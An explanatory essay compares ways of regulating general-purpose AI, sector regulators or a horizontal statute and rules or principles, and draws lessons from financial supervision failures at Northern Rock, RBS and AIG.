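# Sector Regulators or a Horizontal AI Law for General-Purpose AI

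## Two separate choices: who regulates, and how specific the requirements are

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots, each of which can draft a letter, write software and answer a question about tax. Under the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, such a model shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into a variety of downstream systems (*Recital 97*). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) counted only a handful of companies building them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

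Governments can leave general-purpose AI to the regulators that already oversee banking, medicines or broadcasting, pass one law that covers AI across the economy, or combine the two. Debates often conflate this choice with that of how detailed the requirements on companies should be. Governments can make the two choices independently, and considering them separately makes any regulator's record easier to interpret.

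### From developer to user

The developer of a model is the company that trains it, the deployer is the organisation that uses it in a product or service, and the user is the person who interacts with that product or service. EU law has similar categories. In the text of the Act that Digital Policy Alert reproduces, a "provider" develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. Often another company between the developer and the deployer adds an interface to the model and sells the result. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that the provider of the model and the provider of the finished system can therefore be different companies, and that both have legal duties.

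Suppose a bank uses one developer's model to sort loan applications, a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes, and a school uses it to tutor pupils in history. Each deployer has its own regulator, which knows things an AI specialist would not, such as what an unfair refusal of credit looks like or which errors in a patient's notes are dangerous. Suppose also that the model tends to invent plausible details when its source documents are incomplete. The bank gets a false income, the hospital a false allergy and the school a false date. Each regulator sees a small problem, with no sign that all three have the same cause, and the developer, which could fix it, may be outside the oversight of all three.

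Some risks arise even before a model is sold. A developer may train a model that is good at breaking into computer systems, then test it or use it internally. At that point, there is no bank, hospital or school using the model for a sector regulator to inspect.

### Four combinations

A sector regulator is a public body with legal powers over one industry or one kind of harm. A horizontal statute is one law that applies to a technology in all sectors. The choice between them is about who regulates.

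Requirements can be written as specific rules or broad principles. A rule is specific enough that a firm can judge in advance whether it complies, while a principle leaves someone to work out later how it applies to a given case. Schuett and colleagues use driving as an example, where a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. For frontier AI, a rule might require developers to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and a principle might require that models be "safe and secure".

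Policymakers can write a good rule only if they already know what good behaviour is. Rules also go out of date quickly, and they encourage firms to comply superficially or exploit the wording. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests as an example. Principles last longer and leave the detail to firms, which are more likely to have the expertise. But they give firms less certainty, cost more to enforce, and can make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

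Sector regulators and horizontal laws can each use broad principles or specific rules, and real examples exist of all four combinations. In AI policy, though, people tend to pair sector regulators with principles and horizontal law with rules, largely because of two prominent examples. Britain asked its existing regulators to apply broad principles, while the EU wrote a long statute. The pairing also has some logic, since a regulator that knows an industry well is in a good position to interpret a vague duty.

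| | Rules | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| **Sector regulator** | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's detailed requirements for reactor licences | The eleven Principles for Business of Britain's Financial Services Authority |
| **Horizontal statute** | The EU AI Act's computing threshold for models with systemic risk | The EU AI Act's broadly worded "essential requirements" |

The nuclear commission oversees one industry. Schuett and colleagues use it as an example of rule-based regulation because operators have had to follow detailed regulations and guidelines to obtain a licence. From the 1990s, the commission moved some way towards principles. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) was Britain's financial regulator before and during the 2008 crisis. Julia Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) describes the FSA's principles as general, unquantified standards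 of behaviour covering integrity, reasonable care and fairness to customers.

The AI Act appears twice in the table. Its threshold for "systemic risk", which in this law means large-scale risk from the most capable models, is 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs in training a model. A developer can calculate this figure in advance. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank that compared the EU's and China's approaches in February 2023, found the draft Act's "essential requirements" much vaguer. It expected standards bodies, courts and national regulators to spend years working out their precise meaning. Because one law can contain both kinds of requirement, Schuett and colleagues prefer to judge the specificity of each requirement separately and consider it an oversimplification to call a whole regime "rule-based".

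The Carnegie comparison calls China's AI regulations "vertical", meaning that each one targets a particular application or type of AI. One regulation covered recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online and can also set prices or assign work. Another covered "deep synthesis", the generation of new content such as deepfakes. These regulations are much narrower than a general AI law, but they differ from regulation by sector because a news app, a shop and a delivery firm can all use recommendation algorithms.

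The Chinese regulations are just as mixed in how specific they are. The deep synthesis regulation required providers to get a person's consent before manipulating their image or voice, which is fairly specific. The recommendation algorithm regulation required providers to "vigorously disseminate positive energy". The Carnegie Endowment argued that requirements this vague shift power from companies to officials, who can then demand whatever changes they want. Both regulations also required developers to file information in a common algorithm registry, so the vertical system includes a horizontal tool.

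The comparison concluded that neither approach is fully sufficient on its own. A purely horizontal law cannot set specific requirements for every use, and many separate regulations are expensive to comply with and hard to coordinate. This reasoning is persuasive, but it is limited to how the laws were designed. In early 2023 the AI Act was still a draft and the Chinese regulations were new, so there was little enforcement to learn from.

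### When a rule is worth its cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) analysed the choice between rules and principles in economic terms. Kaplow calls principles "standards", a usage unrelated to the technical standards that engineers write. He distinguishes the two by timing: the lawmaker settles the content of a rule before anyone acts, while an adjudicator settles the content of a standard afterwards. He treats the level of detail as a separate matter, since a rule settled in advance can be very simple. Rules typically take more work to create, because someone must find out the right answer first. Standards typically take more work to use, because each person must predict how an adjudicator will interpret them, and the adjudicator must then decide what they require.

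Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 each time. After *n* applications, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 5*n*. The standard is cheaper through the 22nd application, when it has cost 120 and the rule 122. From the 23rd, the rule is cheaper, at 123 against 125, and the difference grows by 4 with each further application.

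This explains why rules suit common situations. Millions of people drive on motorways, so it is worth working out a speed limit once. The body that writes a rule bears most of its cost, but much of the cost of a standard falls on the firms that have to interpret it. A regulator with a small budget may therefore prefer standards even where rules would be cheaper overall.

So far the rule lasts for ever. If the technology changes so fast that the regulator must rewrite the rule every year, while the standard stays as it is, the totals over five years look like this:

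| Applications a year | Rule written once | Rule rewritten every year | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 550 | 260 |
| 24 | 220 | 620 | 610 |
| 25 | 225 | 625 | 635 |
| 100 | 600 | 1,000 | 2,510 |

The rule now needs about 25 applications every year to be worthwhile, compared with 23 in total before. Frontier AI may well fall short of that. If five developers each released two major models a year, there would be ten applications, and the standard would cost less than half as much as the annually rewritten rule. The standard would still be cheaper with twice as many developers. But its advantage depends on rapid change as well as few applications. Even with ten applications a year, a rule that stayed good for five years would be the cheapest option in the table.

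Deployers include thousands of banks, hospitals and schools, which face many of the same questions, such as whether to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Because so many organisations share these questions, rules can be the better choice for deployers even if principles are better for developers.

The example counts the cost of writing and applying the law, but not the harm when someone gets it wrong. Kaplow notes that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. Suppose that one in a hundred applications of the standard leads to a mistake costing 1,000, and that the rule would prevent all such mistakes. Each application of the standard then costs an extra 10 on average. With ten applications a year for five years, the standard now costs 760, more than the annually rewritten rule at 550. But if the regulator knows no better than the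 developer, and the rule leads to just as many mistakes, the rule's total rises to 1,050 and the standard is cheaper again.

How specific the requirements should be therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone can yet say what safe development consists of. Schuett and colleagues think that mostly nobody can. They recommend starting with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers meet them, and moving towards rules as good practice emerges. Some requirements could be rules already, such as which categories of information developers must report. They say this advice assumes, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent safety measures and that regulators can judge a developer's practices more easily than they can prescribe them. If those assumptions fail, they accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better. Their advice also has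 a drawback that the simple model omits. Principles are easy to write, but regulators would have to hire expert staff before they could closely oversee how companies interpret them.

### The rulebook and the regulator's behaviour

Black distinguishes formal principles-based regulation, in which principles dominate the rulebook, from substantive principles-based regulation, in which the regulator behaves in the way people associate with principles. Either can exist without the other, so the written requirements alone do not show how a regulator works.

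British Columbia's securities regulator rewrote the province's securities law around principles in 2004, but the new law never came into force. The regulator changed its approach anyway, and in Black's account delivered principles-based regulation "without the principles". A regulator can also have written principles and a long rulebook, as the FSA did with its eleven principles and several thousand pages of rules and guidance. Black thought that detailed rules had a proper place there, since principles need rules beneath them in some areas. Principles are also needed to catch firms that exploit gaps in the detailed rules.

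*The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010), written after the financial crisis, describes what substantive principles-based regulation involves. Regulators and firms repeatedly discuss, with reasons, what a principle is for and how it applies. They settle disputes by looking to its purpose more than its exact words. The regulator deliberately relies on firms' own management and controls. Enforcement has to take account of a firm's attitude, because a firm that interprets a principle always runs some risk of reading it differently from the regulator. If the regulator punishes every minor breach, firms will demand precise rules to protect themselves, and the principles will turn into a detailed code. A very detailed rulebook can also come to work like a set of principles when officials apply it flexibly.

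This makes it harder to learn from a regulatory failure. When a bank collapses under a regulator known for relying on broad principles, the wording of those principles may be to blame. But the regulator may also have rarely visited the bank or accepted its answers too easily, which could happen with a rulebook of any length.

Black's work also raises a doubt about how well principles suit AI developers. Drawing on the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, Black argues that negotiation, which principles make easier, works best with firms that are well informed and well intentioned, and that clear-cut rules work better with firms that are neither. Frontier developers don't fit either description well, because they know more about their models than anyone else does, yet Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to make them spend too little on safety. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it is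 unclear whether this favors principles or rules, since a company with poor incentives could interpret a principle too loosely but could equally game a rule. Black also says that principles succeed only if the regulator and the firm trust each other. Some of that trust has to exist before the system starts, and a new AI regulator would have no existing relationship with developers to draw on.

### Five questions for comparing regimes

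For a general-purpose model, whether a particular risk is under control depends on the answers to five practical questions. The choice of regulator and the choice between rules and principles do not determine it.

1. Who can see the risk? A financial regulator can examine how a bank uses a model, but the evidence about the model itself, such as its training and its internal test results, sits with the developer. Schuett and colleagues suggest duties to share information, powers to investigate, and perhaps regulators with permanent desks in developers' offices.

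2. Who has power over the developer? A regulator may understand a problem perfectly and still have authority only over the bank. It can then tell the bank to stop using a model, but it cannot tell the developer to retrain it. A horizontal statute can place duties directly on the developer, though it does so only if its authors choose to.

3. Who has the expertise? Two kinds are necessary. A specialist AI body may understand models and know little about hospitals, while a medical regulator has the opposite problem. The Carnegie Endowment warned that sector regulators without technical staff and money would be outmatched by the companies they are supposed to constrain.

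4. How fast can the requirements change? A legislature usually moves slowly, an agency with power to issue regulations can move faster, and a regulator can sometimes change its guidance or its interpretation of a principle without any new law. Amending a statute is possible all the same. The consolidated text of the AI Act dated 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, already contains an article that a later EU regulation inserted.

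5. Who can stop a dangerous activity? Some powers work before the event, for instance a requirement to obtain a licence or to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Fines and lawsuits come afterwards. They may deter a company, but they do not interrupt a test that is going wrong. An order to halt one has to come from someone who knows about it in time and has legal authority over the company running it. If a financial regulator orders the bank to switch off its loan tool, the same model carries on working in the hospital, in the school and on the developer's own computers.

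## Britain's Financial Services Authority and the failure of Northern Rock

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had legal power over every bank in Britain. It could demand information from them and change much of its rulebook without going to Parliament. Yet it missed the weakness that brought down Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, in September 2007. The evidence points more towards poor supervision than towards the FSA's self-described "principles-based" approach, which many people blamed after the crisis. Supervision here means a regulator's continuing examination of a firm, as distinct from writing rules or punishing breaches. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because the FSA treated its principles-based approach as a reason to examine some banks less closely.

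### Principles, detailed rules and a "light touch"

The FSA was responsible for both prudential regulation, which aims to keep firms financially sound, and conduct regulation, which aims to make them treat customers properly. Its eleven Principles for Businesses covered both. One required firms to keep adequate financial resources, another required adequate systems for managing risk, and the sixth required firms to treat customers fairly. The Principles had the legal force of rules, so the FSA could punish a firm for breaching them. The FSA's first leaders had reassured firms that it would not act on the breach of a principle alone, but according to Black, 30% of its enforcement actions relied solely on principles by 2006–07, and 44% did a year later.

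In 2007 the FSA gave four main reasons for relying more on principles. Two were the familiar arguments that principles last longer and that long rulebooks encourage superficial compliance. The FSA also said that detailed rules had failed to prevent misconduct such as the mis-selling of financial products, and that senior managers and small firms would find principles easier to understand. These reasons all concern how to write requirements and don't address how the FSA's staff would find out whether a bank was meeting them, which turned out to be the problem at Northern Rock.

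The FSA kept the thousands of pages of detailed rules beneath the Principles, partly because EU law left it little choice. Where it had more freedom, it sometimes cut its rules sharply. For example, it reduced its money laundering rules to two pages and relied on an industry group's guidance for the rest.

Ministers wanted the Financial Services Authority (FSA) to supervise firms lightly. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the regulator's own inquiry into a later and larger collapse, contains some of the best evidence of this. In May 2005 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". That month the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, worried in a speech that heavy-handed supervision was holding back innovation. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote back to reassure him that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the country's largest banks.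 The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object. By 2011 the FSA considered that level of staffing severely deficient.

London was competing with New York for financial business, and Black describes principles-based regulation as a weapon in that contest. In 2006 the FSA also introduced a "regulatory dividend" for firms that were well run and open with the regulator. These firms could expect benefits such as lower capital requirements, less frequent risk assessments and more reliance on their own managers. The FSA presented the dividend as a benefit of its more principles-based approach, but it was a choice about supervision, and a regulator could have kept all eleven Principles without it.

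### How Northern Rock ran out of money

Traditional mortgage banks lend out their customers' savings, but Northern Rock grew too fast to rely on savings alone. In the ten years to 2007 it became Britain's fifth-largest mortgage provider, with assets of more than £100 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). Savers' money fell from 62.7% of its total funding at the end of 1997 to 22.4% at the end of 2006. To fill the gap, the bank borrowed in wholesale markets, where banks and investors lend each other large sums, and sold existing mortgages to raise cash for new ones.

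This model is risky because mortgages last for decades while many wholesale loans last for months. Suppose a bank has £100 million in mortgages and funds £20 million of them with three-month loans. Every three months it has to borrow that £20 million again, because its mortgage customers might repay only about £1 million in that time. If lenders refuse, the bank cannot pay what it owes, even if every customer is paying on time. Regulators call this liquidity risk. Banks hold capital, which is mainly shareholders' money, against a different risk, which is that customers will not repay their loans.

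In August 2007, bad debts in the American mortgage market made banks reluctant to lend to each other. Northern Rock struggled to replace its borrowing and asked the Bank of England for emergency support. On 14 September it announced that the Treasury had authorised a loan. Customers queued outside its branches and withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days, about a fifth of its savers' deposits. It was Britain's first bank run in almost 150 years.

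On 17 September the Treasury announced that it would guarantee Northern Rock's deposits. The queues disappeared, but savers withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month. The guarantees eventually covered up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities. The government nationalised the bank on 22 February 2008.

The authorities had few good alternatives. British law had no special insolvency procedure for banks, so savers in a bankrupt Northern Rock would have lost access to their money for months. Winding the bank down would also have been slow, because it closed accounts by hand. It estimated that repaying everyone would take up to 12 weeks, with errors in a quarter of cases. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA shared responsibility for financial stability. They had identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing institution in 2004, but the National Audit Office found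 that they did not treat closing those gaps as a priority.

### What the FSA's auditors found

In October 2007 the FSA asked its internal auditors to review its supervision of Northern Rock since January 2005. They found that supervisors had held only eight "close and continuous" meetings with the bank by 9 August 2007. The FSA was supposed to use these scheduled meetings with managers to keep track of important firms. Northern Rock had none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007, according to Moore's *The blame game* (2008), a newspaper account of the audit. Two were by telephone, and five took place on a single day, so the eight meetings fell on at most four days.

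Moore reports that the five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings between January and August 2007, so the correct comparison is with the seven of Northern Rock's eight meetings that took place that year. Staff estimates for earlier years, given in the FSA's later inquiry into the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), make the gap even wider.

| Scheduled supervisory meetings | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
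| Northern Rock | 0 | 1 | 7 (to 9 August) |
| RBS | 25 | 25 | 33 |
| Average of the five largest retail banking groups | 41 | 59 | 62 (43 to August) |

Over the period the auditors reviewed, the average large bank had roughly 140 meetings with the FSA, while Northern Rock had eight. A smaller bank would normally need fewer, but the FSA classed Northern Rock as "high impact", meaning that its failure could do serious damage.

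The FSA decided how much attention to give each firm by scoring how much harm various events could cause and how likely they were. In February 2006 an internal panel reviewed Northern Rock and lengthened the gap between the bank's full risk assessments from two years to three. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) describes this as the lightest regime available. The panel also set no programme of work to reduce the bank's risks, making Northern Rock the only high-impact firm without one.

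The panel had little chance of seeing what made Northern Rock unusual. The FSA did not require supervisors to give such panels any developed financial analysis, so nobody had to compare the bank's reliance on wholesale funding with that of other banks. The staff who knew Northern Rock best were also poorly placed to make the comparison, because until June 2006 it belonged to a department that mainly supervised insurers. It then moved to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group, and joined other deposit-taking banks only in February 2007. The Birmingham Post reported that three heads of department had overseen the bank in two and a half years, and that none of them had met it since January 2005. Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock* reported that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, told MPs that just three of its more than 2,000 staff worked permanently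 on Northern Rock, though others visited regularly.

The auditors blamed too little engagement with the bank, too little oversight by managers, too few staff and poor use of the information the FSA already had. They thought the FSA's general approach was sound but badly applied in this case. The FSA's board agreed and reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation in a press release that Mondo Visione republished. The board added that even acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. *FSA replies to Treasury’s allegations of failure* reported that MPs on the Treasury Committee went further, concluding that the FSA had failed in its duty as a supervisor.

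The board's point about the outcome is fair for the summer of 2007, when a bank short of cash could do little to obtain more. It is weaker for February 2006, when Northern Rock still had eighteen months to slow its lending or build up assets it could sell quickly. The FSA might not have insisted on this, however, because its policy gave liquidity a low priority at every bank.

### Changes after the crisis

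In October 2008 the government asked the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, to explain the crisis. *The Turner Review* (Financial Services Authority, 2009) starts with the world economy. High savings in countries such as China helped push interest rates down, and investors looked for investments that paid slightly more. Banks met this demand by turning loans into increasingly complex securities. Household debt grew quickly in Britain and America, while lenders lowered their standards and rising house prices hid the cost.

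According to Turner, supervisors had trusted markets to correct themselves and bank managers to make sensible decisions. They checked that a bank had the right committees, procedures and reporting lines, but not whether its business made sense. The review recommended that they also examine business models and strategies, and treat liquidity as at least as important as capital.

Sants made a related argument in a speech in March 2009. He said the FSA would still judge firms by the results of their actions, but that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". This made the failure sound like a matter of bankers' characters, but at Northern Rock the FSA had hardly met the managers whose judgement it relied on.

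The FSA began changing its supervision in 2007 and 2008, before Turner's review. Black reports that it increased its supervisory staff by 30% and moved its risk specialists from the edge of the organisation to the centre. The specialists had to approve every supervisory plan, and at least one had to attend important internal meetings. The FSA's team supervising RBS shrank from seven people in early 2005 to the equivalent of four and a half in October 2007, then grew to 23 by June 2011.

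The FSA also began to test whether senior appointees were competent. Previously it had mostly checked that they were respectable, including whether they had committed driving offences. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 applicants, or about one in thirteen. The threat of punishment also grew, with fines rising by 53% in 2009–10.

Through all this, the eleven Principles stayed in place, and the character of the rulebook hardly changed. Black found that the FSA had mainly changed how it supervised large banks. It still relied on their managers to run them properly, but it now tested what those managers told it and was prepared to challenge their decisions. But Black thought that the FSA had lost the trust in firms that principles-based regulation needs. The new supervision might therefore have been better but less "principles-based" in the sense the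 FSA first intended.

The government then broke up the FSA. The Financial Services Act 2012 gave prudential supervision of banks and insurers to a new Prudential Regulation Authority within the Bank of England, and conduct regulation to the Financial Conduct Authority, which inherited the Principles. A committee at the Bank became responsible for systemic risk, which in finance means the risk that one failure spreads through the system. The new bodies began work in April 2013.

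### How far the principles were to blame

The best evidence against the principles comes from RBS, which failed in October 2008 and needed £45.5 billion of government capital. Supervisors had not neglected RBS as they had Northern Rock. They held 511 meetings with it from 2005 until its failure, slightly more than the average for large banks, and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) concluded that they had mostly done what their superiors expected. The fault lay in the approach, under which supervisors relied on assurances from the bank's board and did not regard questioning its strategy as their job. They gave RBS a regulatory dividend in 2006 and again in 2007. In 2007 RBS also led the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which did not need the FSA's approval, after receiving two lever arch folders and a CD of information about ABN AMRO.

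So the FSA could not blame everything on a careless team, as its auditors had more or less done in 2008. Its senior managers had reduced the number of people supervising RBS while emphasizing principles and firms' responsibility for themselves. Broad principles had made it easier to think that a small staff was enough. With a rule that banks must hold a certain amount of cash, someone at least has to check the amount.

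The failure of detailed rules on bank capital weakens that argument for detailed regulation. These requirements, known as the Basel rules after the committee of regulators that drafts them, were among the most elaborate in finance. They compare a bank's capital with its assets, after weighting each type of asset for risk. Under the first version, a loan to a company counted in full and a residential mortgage at half its value. The second, Basel II, let large banks calculate the weights with their own models, and a bank the size of RBS could have more than a hundred models and asset categories.

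The FSA's inquiry found no sign that RBS had broken the minimum capital requirement. But when its staff recalculated the bank's capital ratio at the end of 2007 using the stricter definitions that regulators adopted after the crisis, they got about 2%. The new minimum is 4.5%, and the largest banks need at least 9.5% in normal times to pay dividends without restriction. RBS had complied with a detailed rule that was far too weak. The FSA's risk specialists also spent a large share of their time in 2006 and 2007 checking banks' models for Basel II, when they could have been examining the banks.

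The liquidity rules were also poor. The FSA acknowledged their defects in a 2003 discussion paper but decided in April 2004 not to follow it up with proposals, partly because it was busy with capital reform. The liquidity rules matter more for Northern Rock than the capital rules do, and better ones could well have helped. But the Principle requiring adequate financial resources already gave supervisors a basis for challenging the bank's funding, if they had looked at it closely enough to see the need.

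The FSA was capable of using a principle in this way. From 2004 it ran an initiative called Treating Customers Fairly, named after the sixth Principle. Firms had to show that they achieved six outcomes at every stage, from designing a product to dealing with customers after the sale, and had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. Black considers this far from light touch and suggests that the FSA's supervision of banks' finances was, if anything, "not principles based enough". Politics helps to explain the difference. Consumers vote, and countries were not competing for retail customers, whereas the big banks could move their wholesale business abroad.

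The legal scholar Cristie Ford also defended principles in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010), arguing that they remained viable, but only for a regulator with enough staff, information and expertise, an ability to cope with complex markets, and real independence from the industry. This defence is convincing up to a point, but the conditions are hard to meet. The FSA did not meet them, even though it was a large regulator with a worldwide reputation. Governments that choose principles because they want regulation to be cheap and unobtrusive are unlikely to pay for the supervision that principles need to work.

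The FSA was a single regulator for the whole of finance, so dividing responsibility among many regulators cannot have been the main cause either. Countries with several regulators, including the United States, also had disastrous failures. Britain's problem was partly that the same supervisors handled both the soundness of banks and their treatment of customers, and in calm years they put customers first. Between January 2006 and July 2007, only one of the 61 major topics discussed by the FSA's board concerned the soundness of banks. Treating Customers Fairly, the initiative in which a principle had worked well, added to the imbalance by taking up supervisors' time. A single regulator with a wide remit may have the power to deal with a risk and still give it almost no attention.

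### The payment protection insurance ruling

Payment protection insurance was meant to cover a borrower's repayments after an illness or the loss of a job. For years, banks sold it alongside loans and credit cards to people who could never have claimed on it, including some who were self-employed, and to people who didn't know they had bought it. In 2010 the FSA told firms to take the Principles into account when deciding whether a customer who complained deserved compensation. If complaints revealed a recurring problem, firms also had to consider whether they owed money to customers who had not complained.

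The British Bankers' Association, the industry's trade body, asked the High Court to overturn these measures. The FSA had written detailed rules for selling insurance, and the association's main argument was that the FSA could not use a vague Principle to demand more than those rules did. Customers had no right to sue over a breach of the Principles, so the association also argued that a breach should not lead to compensation by other means.

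In April 2011 Mr Justice Ouseley rejected the challenge. He held that firms always had to comply with the Principles, and that the detailed rules applied them to specific situations without replacing them. The bar on private lawsuits limited what customers could do in court, but did not stop the FSA or the financial ombudsman from considering the Principles when dealing with redress. The banks did not appeal. By the time the scheme wound down, after a final deadline for complaints in August 2019, firms had paid customers more than £38 billion.

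The Principles worked here because they applied to conduct that the detailed rules had not fully anticipated. If the banks had won, any firm that found a gap in the rules could have kept the money it made from it. But the compensation arrived years after most of the sales, and the Principles had not prevented the mis-selling. Late enforcement was still useful because the firms could identify many of the victims, calculate their losses and afford to repay them. A bank run, by contrast, has to be stopped within days, and its costs fall largely on people who were never the bank's customers.

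## America's divided financial regulators, AIG and the Dodd-Frank Act

Britain had one regulator for all of finance when Northern Rock failed. The United States had several federal agencies, plus banking and insurance regulators in every state. Two American failures show the dangers of this arrangement. At the insurer AIG, a regulator of savings banks was responsible for a derivatives business it barely understood. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched from two regulators to one it expected to be less demanding. But regulators also had powers they did not use, so divided responsibility explains only part of the damage.

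### Who regulated what before 2008

| Regulator | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Banks with a national charter |
| Federal Reserve (the Fed) | Companies that owned banks, and state-chartered banks that had joined the Federal Reserve System |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Other state-chartered banks, and the insurance of deposits |
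| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Savings banks, or "thrifts", and the companies that owned them |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Securities markets and investment firms |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Futures markets |
| State regulators | Insurers, state-chartered banks and many mortgage lenders |

A bank's charter, the licence under which it operated, largely determined who supervised it. Two lenders could offer the same mortgage and answer to different agencies, and no agency was responsible for the system as a whole. John Snow, the Treasury Secretary until 2006, called the regulators together to discuss poor mortgage lending. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that Congress set up to investigate the crisis, that their reaction was "there may be a problem. But it's not in my field of view".

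Banks could also change regulator by changing charter. Rosen (2005) counted 2,298 switches, an average of 85 a year, and found that about one bank in nine had switched. Changes in the law explain some of these moves, so not all of them were regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that it falls under a weaker regulator or rule. But an agency had a financial reason to keep its banks happy, since part of its budget depended on the number and size of the firms it oversaw. When Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost fees equal to 2% of its budget, according to *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?* (2001).

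### AIG and the savings-bank regulator

AIG's subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts that work much like insurance on a loan or bond. A bank that owned $100 million of mortgage-backed securities could buy protection on them from AIG, which would cover the loss if the securities defaulted. Many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as collateral when the market price of the securities or AIG's own credit rating fell. If the price fell to $80 million, the bank might demand $20 million immediately, even if every homeowner was still paying their mortgage. AIG could therefore run out of cash long before it had to pay for any defaults.

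The subsidiary benefited from AIG's top credit rating because AIG guaranteed everything it did. In December 2005 it decided to stop selling these swaps on mortgage securities, after noticing that lending standards were slipping. By then it had $80 billion of obligations, according to the *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), an OTS regional director's testimony to Congress. *September 2008*, the AIG chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, found that the company had sold the swaps without putting up initial collateral, setting aside capital or hedging the risk. State insurance regulators could not require any of these safeguards, because Congress had barred them from regulating swaps as insurance.

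AIG's parent company came under OTS supervision when AIG opened a savings bank in 2000. The bank had about $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's $1 trillion. The agency wanted a bigger role. European law required foreign financial groups to have a home supervisor that oversaw the entire company, and the OTS worked to persuade the EU that it could do this for AIG. It promised continuous on-site reviews of the group and its subsidiaries, and won recognition in January 2007. John Reich, the OTS director at the time, later told the commission that he had not understood what the role required.

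In March 2006 OTS examiners told AIG's board about weaknesses in Financial Products' stress testing and credit risk management, and in early 2007 they advised the company to revisit the assumptions in its models. In June 2007 the OTS took formal action against the small savings bank over its mortgage lending and made AIG reserve $128 million for affected borrowers. In July it did a limited review of the swaps, concluded that the risk was too small to measure and postponed a fuller examination, citing a lack of time and staff. A week after the review, Goldman Sachs sent Financial Products its first demand for collateral.

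AIG reported billions of dollars in losses in February 2008, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) lowered its rating of the company in March. In August, OTS officials told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they were "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash. That same month, an analyst at the New York Fed, which did not supervise AIG, concluded that the company was under growing pressure. The OTS began its thorough review of AIG's credit default swaps in September, ten days before AIG sought a rescue, and finished it more than a month after the company failed.

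Finn argued that Congress had told the OTS to protect savings banks from their owners, not to protect the owners or the wider economy, and that the European role had given it no extra powers. This describes the agency's purpose fairly, but it is a weaker excuse for what the agency missed. Finn himself testified that the OTS could examine a parent company and its subsidiaries, and it had already examined this one. Reich compared the OTS in charge of AIG to "a gnat on an elephant", and the commission concluded that the OTS lacked the ability to supervise a company as large and complex as AIG and had misunderstood its responsibilities.

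Better communication between regulators would probably not have been enough. Regulators in more than 100 countries oversaw some part of AIG, and the OTS signed information-sharing agreements with the most important ones. From 2006 it also held an annual meeting where they could question the company and talk privately. But the other regulators' reports could not make up for the OTS's failure to measure the danger in Financial Products.

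Regulating the swaps as insurance would also have left another weakness at AIG in place, its securities lending. AIG's insurance companies lent out securities in return for cash, most of which they had to repay or renew every two weeks on average. They invested much of that cash in longer-term mortgage securities, which then lost value. The portfolio peaked at $90 billion, and the insurers' own regulators had approved the agreements behind it. Finn had an obvious interest in pointing out other regulators' mistakes, but the commission also describes the lending programme as a serious strain on AIG.

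On 15 September 2008 the credit rating agencies downgraded AIG, setting off more demands for collateral. The next day the Fed agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80%. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* puts the government's maximum specific commitment at $182.3 billion and the most AIG had received at any one time at $141.8 billion. The Fed got its loans back, and the Treasury had sold its holdings by 2013.

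### Countrywide changes regulator

In November 2006 Countrywide, America's biggest mortgage lender, announced that it wanted to become a savings bank so that it could work with one federal regulator instead of two, as the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006) reported. The OTS would replace the OCC and the Fed.

Countrywide's internal documents, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission obtained, mention other attractions. A briefing paper described the OTS as less intrusive than the Fed and generally considered less sophisticated. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, was worried about the Fed's attitude to "pay option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. He wrote that the Fed was "troubled by pay options while the OTS is not". The OTS had also been advertising the benefits of its supervision as part of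 an "outreach effort".

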